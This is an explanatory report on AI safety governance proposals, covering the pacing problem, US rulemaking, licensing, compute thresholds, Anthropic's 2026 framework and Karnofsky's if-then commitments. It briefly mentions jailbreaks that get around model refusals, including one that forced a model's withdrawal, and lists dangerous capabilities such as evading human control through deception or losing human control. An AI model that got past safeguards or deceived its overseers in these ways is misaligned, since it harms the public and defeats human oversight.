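# AI safety researchers' proposals for governance that keeps pace with AI capabilities

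## Why lawmaking falls behind AI, and three ways to speed it up

AI governance consists of the laws, agency rules, technical standards and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. Since 2023, researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, have proposed ways for governments to respond to new AI capabilities without passing a new statute for each one. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a mix of safety standards, reporting duties and licences. The paper had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky set out another proposal, the "if-then commitment", which requires certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

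Both proposals respond to what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The term predates the current wave of AI: it is the subtitle of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, and the law professor Gary Marchant explained it in a 2018 ASU News article about driverless cars, 3D printing and blockchain, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*.

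The gap between the pace of technology and the pace of lawmaking is unusually large for AI. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), points out that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI developers, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that new rules would bind, so he has a stake in their content. He grants that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. Acting earlier is also risky because people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei says Anthropic first backed laws that only required disclosure because a law written in 2023 might have loaded developers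 with paperwork and missed the real dangers.

### From bill to enforceable rule

In the United States, a binding federal rule ordinarily starts with a bill in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the process. A member of the House or Senate introduces the bill, and it goes to a committee, whose chair picks the few bills that will get any attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, industries and citizens' groups testify, and then a markup, where members vote on amendments. Both chambers must then pass the bill with identical wording. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so a minority can delay a bill until enough senators, usually three-fifths, vote to end debate. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding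 a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

This process mainly gives the public a decision by people it can vote out, since House members face election every two years and senators every six. The public can also listen to hearings and sometimes testify, though a bill can advance without a hearing.

Congress usually leaves the technical detail to an agency, which can act only within the powers that a statute gives it. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes how the agency then makes a rule, through a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and accepts comments from anyone, generally for 30 to 60 days but sometimes for 180 or more. It must base its decision on the record of data, expert opinion and argument, not on the number of comments for and against,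 and respond to the major criticisms when it publishes the final rule. For significant rules, a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the text before and after the comment period. Congress can still void the final rule by passing a resolution that the President signs.

Finally, a person or company harmed by a rule can ask a court to set it aside, arguing that it is unconstitutional, exceeds the agency's legal authority, skipped the required procedure or is arbitrary. If the court agrees, the agency may have to start again with a new draft. An agency that wants to amend its own rule must also go through notice and comment again, which matters a great deal when the technology is changing quickly.

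### How long the route takes

Some of the delay comes from the rulemaking process itself. According to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), a White House review generally ends within 90 days, and an executive order recommends at least 60 days for comments. Major rules then wait another 60 days before they take effect. Two full reviews, one comment period and the final wait add up to 300 days, not counting the time agency staff spend studying the problem, writing the draft and working through the comments.

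Estimates of how long federal rulemaking takes vary widely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) warns that the sample does not represent all rules. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants protective rules sooner, puts the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a median of 401 days and reports that 46 percent of the rulemakings it counted took less than a year. It argues that a few very slow cases have unfairly hurt the whole system's reputation.

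These figures conflict less than they seem to. GAO measured from when an agency began work, while Cato measured from the first public notice, and a few fourteen-year rules can raise an average while barely changing a median. A typical rule seems to take a little over a year from first notice, and a hard one several years.

Agencies can also go faster in an emergency. If they have "good cause", they may issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 55 major rules that agencies sped up in response to COVID-19, and between two and ten a year issued without a prior draft outside the pandemic years. But agencies can't use powers that Congress never granted, and for AI this was the bigger gap. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, January 2024), a shorter article that shares its main title and two authors with the 2023 paper, considered what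 would happen if the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek found it unclear what, if anything, the government could do. Some emergency and consumer-protection powers might have applied, but Congress had designed none of them for this purpose.

The 2023 paper appeared in July of that year, and it took another 26 months for one state, California, to adopt a disclosure law. SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety practices, became law on 29 September 2025, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). An earlier bill had been vetoed in 2024, as the lawyers Hengesbaugh, Cole and colleagues noted. The California Governor's Office presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government's failure to enact comprehensive AI policy. That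 gap remained the following summer, when Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), reported that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Over part of the same period, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines, rose as follows:

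| Date | Best score reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | Phan and colleagues, who built the test |
| Mid-2026 | 53% | Independent testing of Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 74.2%, with tools | Anthropic, on Claude Fable 5.2 |

The middle figure comes from *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* and the last from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The figures are not strictly comparable, because search and other tools help a model, and Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions. An academic exam also doesn't measure danger. Still, differences in test conditions are unlikely to explain a rise that large in 22 months. Release dates may offer a better comparison. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had upgraded it twice by 9 November, about five months later. A federal rule proposed on the day of the first release would typically still have been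 most of a year from completion.

### Frontier models and training compute

The 2023 paper proposes regulating only *frontier AI models*, which Anderljung and colleagues define as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks; the systems behind chatbots are a familiar example. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented strength, and evading human control through deception.

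The word "could" matters in this definition because many of the paper's precautions apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. A definition that required proof would apply too late to be useful. The definition also excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a program built only to predict how toxic a molecule is. The authors think more targeted laws suit these systems better, partly because their builders can hardly fail to foresee the harm.

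*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The figure 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion, recurs in this debate. Lawmakers choose which operations count. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification of the model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

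### Why ordinary regulation struggles: the case as of 2023

Governments have mostly regulated AI by its use, with special rules for settings such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argue that this approach fails to cover some of the gravest risks. Their evidence dates from 2023, when they wrote that no deployed model yet appeared to have capabilities they would define as sufficiently dangerous.

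The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, even after release. In the paper's simplest example, users discovered that a language model solves problems much better when asked to reason step by step, with no change to the model itself. Anderljung and Korinek add that this was discovered nine months after GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, became widely available to researchers. An inspector who had tested GPT-3 on its first day would have underrated it. The authors also point to abilities that seem to improve suddenly as models grow, but they acknowledge that other researchers dispute this, and the prompting example does not depend on it.

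Even a known ability is hard to keep from being misused, which the paper calls the "deployment safety problem". A company might use a model's copywriting skill to draft internal messages, while a propagandist uses the same skill to produce disinformation. The developer cannot see the context of use while building the model, so removing the ability would hurt honest users as well. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. This part of the 2023 argument still holds. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

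Another difficulty, the "proliferation problem", is that models spread quickly and a regulator cannot recall them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The leak shows how fast a developer can lose control of a model, but not how much damage follows. Models can also spread through theft and imitation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 and running a finished one cost vastly less, so far more people can misuse such a model than can build it. Anderljung and colleagues caution that their cases of rapid spread are not necessarily typical and that some were harmless or useful.

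For these reasons, rules that take effect only when a model is used may come too late. By then, the model may have shown abilities no one expected, its safeguards may have failed, and copies may be in the hands of people no regulator can reach. The authors conclude that oversight has to begin while a company is still developing the model. By 2026, Amodei considered the danger beyond doubt, at least for cybersecurity, and cited Anthropic's findings from its model Claude Mythos Preview.

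### Three devices for faster rules

The proposals to close the gap combine three devices, each of which removes a different delay.

With *delegation*, the legislature passes one statute that identifies the danger and gives an agency the power to write and update the detailed rules. Anderljung and colleagues consider an expert regulator that keeps a list of dangerous capabilities and revises it as circumstances change. They warn that the list might be too rigid for the pace of AI, or that the regulator might keep lengthening it until it burdened harmless work. A legislature could guard against the second problem by specifying in the statute the factors the regulator must consider. Delegation avoids the wait for Congress, but an agency bound by notice and comment still needs roughly a year for each revision.

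A *measurable threshold* determines which developers a rule covers, so nobody has to argue over each new model. Training compute is the favourite measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. This partly addresses the unexpected capabilities problem. But as Anderljung and Korinek put it, compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn only a proxy for its risk, so someone may need to adjust the threshold over time.

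With a *trigger agreed in advance*, officials or companies decide now, while things are calmer, what they will do if a test shows a given capability. When the result comes in, the main question left is whether the test was right. Karnofsky's if-then commitments work this way. The approach depends on tests that can find the capability, and the step-by-step prompt shows how a test can miss one.

All three proposals save time by moving a decision out of the slow public process and giving it to someone else. California's legislators have drafted bills that differ on who can change the threshold. In one version of SB 1047, a 2024 bill, the threshold was 10^26 operations until the end of 2026, after which a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have set it, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. SB 53 also uses 10^26, but the state's Department of Technology reviews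 the definitions every year and may only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. The Assembly's analysis of that bill describes the department's role as guidance to the Legislature, which keeps the decision. An office that can reset the number by itself will probably track the technology more closely, but voters can't remove its head as they can a legislator. A regulator's list of dangerous capabilities and a trigger that a company writes for itself raise the same questions about who sets them and who can overturn them.

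## Licences, a regulator and compute thresholds: the 2023 "Frontier AI Regulation" paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* is closer to a set of options than to a draft bill. Anderljung and colleagues state that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by the author's employer. Several authors worked for companies whose products the rules would cover. The authors also disagreed on basic questions, including how to define frontier AI. Some would have included any work that pushes beyond existing capabilities, without first judging whether the result might be dangerous.

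### From voluntary standards to licences

The scheme begins with safety standards, because a regulator can't enforce good practice until someone has defined it. Developers would try out safety practices, standards bodies would adopt the ones that worked, and eventually the government could make them compulsory. Anderljung and colleagues want safety and ethics experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives to help develop the standards and keep revising them as the technology changes.

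The paper offers a first set. A developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would check the work. The result would determine how the developer could release the model, roughly as follows:

| Assessed risk to public safety | Example in the paper | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
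| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Tighter control of the weights and close monitoring, for perhaps 12 months |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could predict which pathogens would escape them | Strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning |
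| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | No release, and possibly deletion |

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months, because users keep finding ways to get better performance from a model. The developer would also need a way to withdraw the model quickly. Withdrawal is hard once the weights are public, so "Frontier AI Regulation" proposes that developers hold back the weights of frontier models until open release looks safe.

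Regulators would also need to see what developers are doing. The paper suggests voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. Because a government file on how the most capable models work would be a target for theft, the paper would have regulators collect only what they need and share it with few people.

Someone then has to make developers comply with the standards. The mildest option is self-certification, in which companies commit to the standards voluntarily and perhaps let an industry body check them. "Frontier AI Regulation" treats this as a useful start but probably too weak for frontier models. A supervisory authority could go further by investigating companies, publicly naming violators, imposing fines and, in the worst cases, shutting a company out of the market. But it would mostly punish violations after they happened, whereas a licence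 would require a developer to get the government's agreement before acting.

A *deployment licence* would be permission to release a model widely. The paper compares it to drug regulation, where a company can sell a drug only after proper testing. A *development licence* would be permission to build the model at all, which is much more intrusive. The paper argues for it on the grounds that a model can do harm before its launch, or without one. Thieves can steal it, and companies use models internally and test them on small groups. A company might also keep a model to itself and sell only the inventions it produces. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it can protect its models from theft and that it assesses the risks before each training run.

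Licences at the research stage are less common, but the United States has some. Anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under restrictions. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. Pathogens are the closer comparison because a stolen pathogen, like a stolen model, can do harm without reaching the market. The comparison is still imperfect because officials already know that the listed pathogens are dangerous, while a development licence would cover a model that doesn't exist yet.

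Anderljung and colleagues recommend licences only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They say that licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive, and warn that rules made too early could entrench mistaken ideas and even hinder safety research.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also warns of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. An agency that knows much less than the companies has to rely on what they tell it. The paper's suggested defences include hiring experts, consulting a wide range of interest groups and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. The paper also acknowledges that a government could abuse the power to decide who may build AI, and it leaves the necessary checks for others to design.

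### Which agency?

The paper doesn't say who the regulator should be. In a footnote, the authors call the question very important and decline to answer it.

Others had already proposed a new regulator. On 16 May 2023, two months before the paper came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to back an agency that would license AI projects above a given level of capability and could revoke licences. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues describe two later Senate proposals in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent licensing body, and Senators Warren and Graham proposed a commission that would license dominant platforms.

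Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) supported a new federal agency for AI but opposed licensing. Its author, Tom Wheeler, chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, where he oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In his experience, broadcasting licences meant to serve the public gradually came to protect the companies that held them. He also doubted that licensing could contain AI, because anyone can download and modify an open model. He compared the problem to pirate radio, citing a station the commission once shut down that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler wanted the agency to set and enforce standards for the effects of all AI, whoever makes it.

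Guha and colleagues advise against a single "super-agency". Existing regulators know their own fields. The FDA, for example, had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022. That expertise is a good reason to leave medical AI with the FDA, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose model that belongs to no agency's field. Anderljung and Korinek found that the government might have no clear power to act on such a model.

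### Compute thresholds

A regulator needs to know which models to look at. The 2023 paper considers covering any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, though the authors did not firmly recommend that number. The amount of compute is known before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally had broader and stronger capabilities. The authors estimated that 10^26 FLOP would have cost around $100 million or more in 2023, so a company that crossed the threshold could presumably afford to comply.

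Lawmakers have since written compute thresholds into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, although the developer can contest this. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, but only the legislature can change California's.

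The threshold needs changing because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

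Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that a fixed threshold would gradually miss dangerous models, and suggested one that falls by formula. But a falling threshold gradually covers too many developers for anyone to license. If the sixfold rate had held since July 2023, a threshold that started at 10^26 would have fallen to about 2 × 10^23 by December 2026. Training a model of that size would cost a little over $200,000 at 2023 prices, which a great many organisations can afford. Anderljung and colleagues say that their scheme relies partly on frontier models staying expensive, and that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate uses and strengthen defences.

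A fixed compute threshold may already miss many models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this figure includes the later stages of training and calls the news bad for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10^26 FLOP, since the claim covers only "most" models. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied to each model separately would exclude most of the models Anthropic released that year.

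In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set common limits based partly on another measure, *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Unlike compute, loss accounts for efficiency gains in that stage. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. Anderljung and colleagues had also noted that loss is a poor guide to how a model will do on any particular task.

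### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the companies that make frontier models instead of looking for the right compute threshold for the models. Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so its performance improved with the computing power used for each answer, which a training threshold ignores. Many people had expected the next big advance to come from a much larger training run. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

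Training compute is also getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute lost when a run fails and has to restart. It is unclear whether training ever ends if a model keeps learning after release. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever method kept them under the threshold.

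Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that regulation cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The figure is only an illustration. They object to basing coverage directly on dangerous capabilities because a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for them, and the public depends heavily on developers to look. Spending is also easier for a legislator to follow than training methods, and it changes less quickly. By their count, only five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

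Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Banks are already regulated this way, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug doesn't normally become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

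A spending test could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues raise a similar objection to the Warren–Graham bill, which would cover only companies with many users. They point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. A spending test would probably cover such a company sooner than a user count would, because companies spend the money before they attract users. But it wouldn't cover a company that copied a leading model cheaply, and falling training costs make that more likely.

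### Would licensing work?

A threshold determines who needs a licence, but the regulator must still decide whether to grant it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the approach that works for medicines could work for AI. They call it *approval regulation*: the regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step. The veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would. Companies also have reason to behave well because they will need approval for later products. A government can require testing without a veto, as President Biden did in a 2023 executive order that made developers report certain results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

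Approval regulation depends on conditions that medicine meets and frontier AI mostly doesn't. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients are all about the same product. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and it may be unclear whether earlier test results still apply. Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They check for liver damage, for example, and have good statistics on it. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell mention the financial stress tests carried out before the 2008 crisis, which didn't consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

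Enforcement is difficult even where regulators have long experience. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. With AI, a regulator might not know that a model exists. They hoped that the data centres used for very large training runs would make development visible, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that some important runs are smaller than people had assumed.

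Guha and colleagues raise similar doubts on practical grounds. Safety tests work best when they resemble real use, as a crash test resembles a crash, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. Developers also update their models constantly, so the regulator has to decide which changes require a new licence. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018. At that speed, a review of Claude Fable 5 that began on its release date would still have been unfinished when the model's second upgrade came out. One possible remedy is an FDA scheme for medical devices that gives companies advance approval for specified kinds of update.

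Cost is the other problem. Guha and colleagues cite a median of $985 million to bring a new medicine to market. If AI licences cost anything like that, only the largest companies could apply, and outsiders would have fewer chances to examine models and find their faults. These are arguments by analogy, and a licence with modest requirements would do less harm to competition, though it would probably also do less for safety.

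Carpenter and Ezell stress that they haven't shown licensing to be impossible. Drug approval took decades to develop. A 1906 law let federal officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but usually not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting and learn how to test. Carpenter and Ezell admit, however, that crises drove some of those reforms, and that a society may not recover from the worst kind of AI crisis in time to learn from it.

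### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

The most detailed recent proposal comes from Anthropic (2026), a company it would regulate. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June mainly for the US federal government, combines a compute threshold with a test of company size. A developer would be covered if its models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and it either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

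Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up any of these. Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish its own view. Companies might look for lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

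Anthropic lists options for a power to block releases but doesn't commit to one. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or used an unqualified evaluator, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Possible checks on the agency include requiring it to go to court first and forbidding it to act on its own estimate of the risk.

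This is much weaker than the 2023 licence. A developer would not need permission in advance, and under the strictest of those checks the agency could not act on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed. But a routine release would not have to wait for a government review, which avoids much of the delay that Guha and colleagues describe.

Anthropic has an interest in the details. It would have to bear the costs, but a large company can do so more easily than a growing rival that has just crossed the threshold. The framework would also set up channels for reporting attempts to copy models by training on their outputs, which would help Anthropic commercially as well as improve security. This is a reason for someone else to choose the thresholds, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong. Like the 2023 paper, the framework doesn't name the regulator, which it calls "the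 Agency" throughout.

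## Karnofsky's if-then commitments and what happened to them

An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". Until a model comes close to X, the developer mostly just has to keep testing, whereas the licences in the 2023 paper would require it to seek permission before anyone knew whether its model was dangerous. Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023, and wrote his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of roughly this kind, now usually called safety frameworks.

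### The weapons example

Karnofsky considers an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of them want to. A model that could guide a novice through making one would remove much of that protection.

The commitment starts from a *tripwire capability*, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that this person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

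If a model has this capability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably defeats determined attempts to get the dangerous advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't yet do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once tests show that the tripwire is near.

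The ideal test would be to give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. Researchers could also have a human expert advise volunteers by chat, as a future model might, then turn the transcripts into automated tests. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those probably can't coach anyone through the real task, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can.

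Because the tests are so indirect, Karnofsky recommends a *buffer*, which means applying the protections when results suggest that the tripwire is fairly close, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it. He also suggests that early voluntary commitments include an *escape clause*, which would let a company stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building more capable models. Otherwise, careful companies might fall behind careless ones. But the clause also means that the promise can lapse in a close race, when outsiders would most want it to hold.

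### What a trigger leaves undecided

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects AI to reach the tripwire capability next year expects the commitment to bring important protections then, while someone who thinks that is decades away, or will never happen, expects it to require little beyond some testing.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio and colleagues called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Requirements would be strict if AI advanced quickly and would relax if progress slowed. The attraction for legislators is that they could pass such a law without predicting when any milestone would arrive. They would still have to choose the capability, find a way to measure it and know which protections would be enough.

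Choosing which capability should trigger a commitment itself requires a forecast of which abilities will be dangerous. That depends partly on conditions outside the model. Karnofsky points out, for example, that tight controls on materials such as synthetic DNA might make some weapons infeasible even with expert advice. He also admits that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet, and that triggers suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

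Even a company that designs its own tests has found measurement difficult. Anthropic adopted the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. A year later, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including step-by-step prompting. The policy had also mentioned a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic couldn't confidently predict capabilities that far ahead with its methods. In February 2026, the company said that ruling out another threshold, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, required more subjective judgement than it would like.

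The current threshold for automated research is not much easier to apply. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the change. Someone would have to separate the effect of automated research from the effects of extra staff and computing power.

It is also hard to know whether the protections will work, since attackers adapt to them. Some protections take years to build, so Karnofsky suggests that companies predict when their models will reach a tripwire and plan their security work accordingly. If a legal trigger fired before the protections existed, a company could comply only by delaying the model, possibly for a long time. Legislators would have to decide beforehand whether they would accept such a delay.

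### From company policies to law

Karnofsky expected companies to experiment first. He thought industry standards and outside audits might become more important after one or two years. Regulators could then write rules once the methods had proved practical, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", which meant around the second half of 2026.

The voluntary stage went roughly as Karnofsky hoped. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting a framework. They describe these frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

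California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how they apply protections. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. In both states, the developer chooses which capabilities trigger protections and what those protections are, and the state can penalise it for not following its framework.

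The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to an if-then rule. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk tiers based on what models can do and describe the protections for each tier. If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must not simply go ahead. The Code fixes part of the consequence, but the developer decides where each tier begins.

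In February 2026 Karnofsky acknowledged that the most promising AI laws had mostly required companies to have a framework. None had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions. He had observed that policymakers are far more willing to require what developers already do. That is a problem for his original plan, because companies are least likely to try the most expensive protections voluntarily.

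### A trigger fires

Early versions of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-3 included stronger protections against the theft of model weights and against misuse. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping novices make weapons was low. It had not shown that the risk was high, but the buffer was meant to bring in protections before that point.

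More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after considerable effort. A trial published that month illustrates the difficulty of getting such evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran something close to the laboratory experiment Karnofsky had described. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on biology tasks in a laboratory, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not significant. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences too.

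So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also took so long that developers had released better models before the results came out. A regulator that waited for this kind of evidence would always be judging an older model.

Karnofsky believes that without the commitment, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks. The policy gave researchers a reason to develop classifiers (AI filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content) and got busy teams across the company to cooperate in using them. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

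The effect on security was more mixed. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 meant protecting the weights even from skilled employees with authorised access. On 14 May 2025, in the same month it activated the protections, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available. Even so, a commitment provides less assurance if the company can narrow the promised safeguards just as its models approach the capability that triggers them.

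### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led work on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, and version 3 removed the language that implied such a promise.

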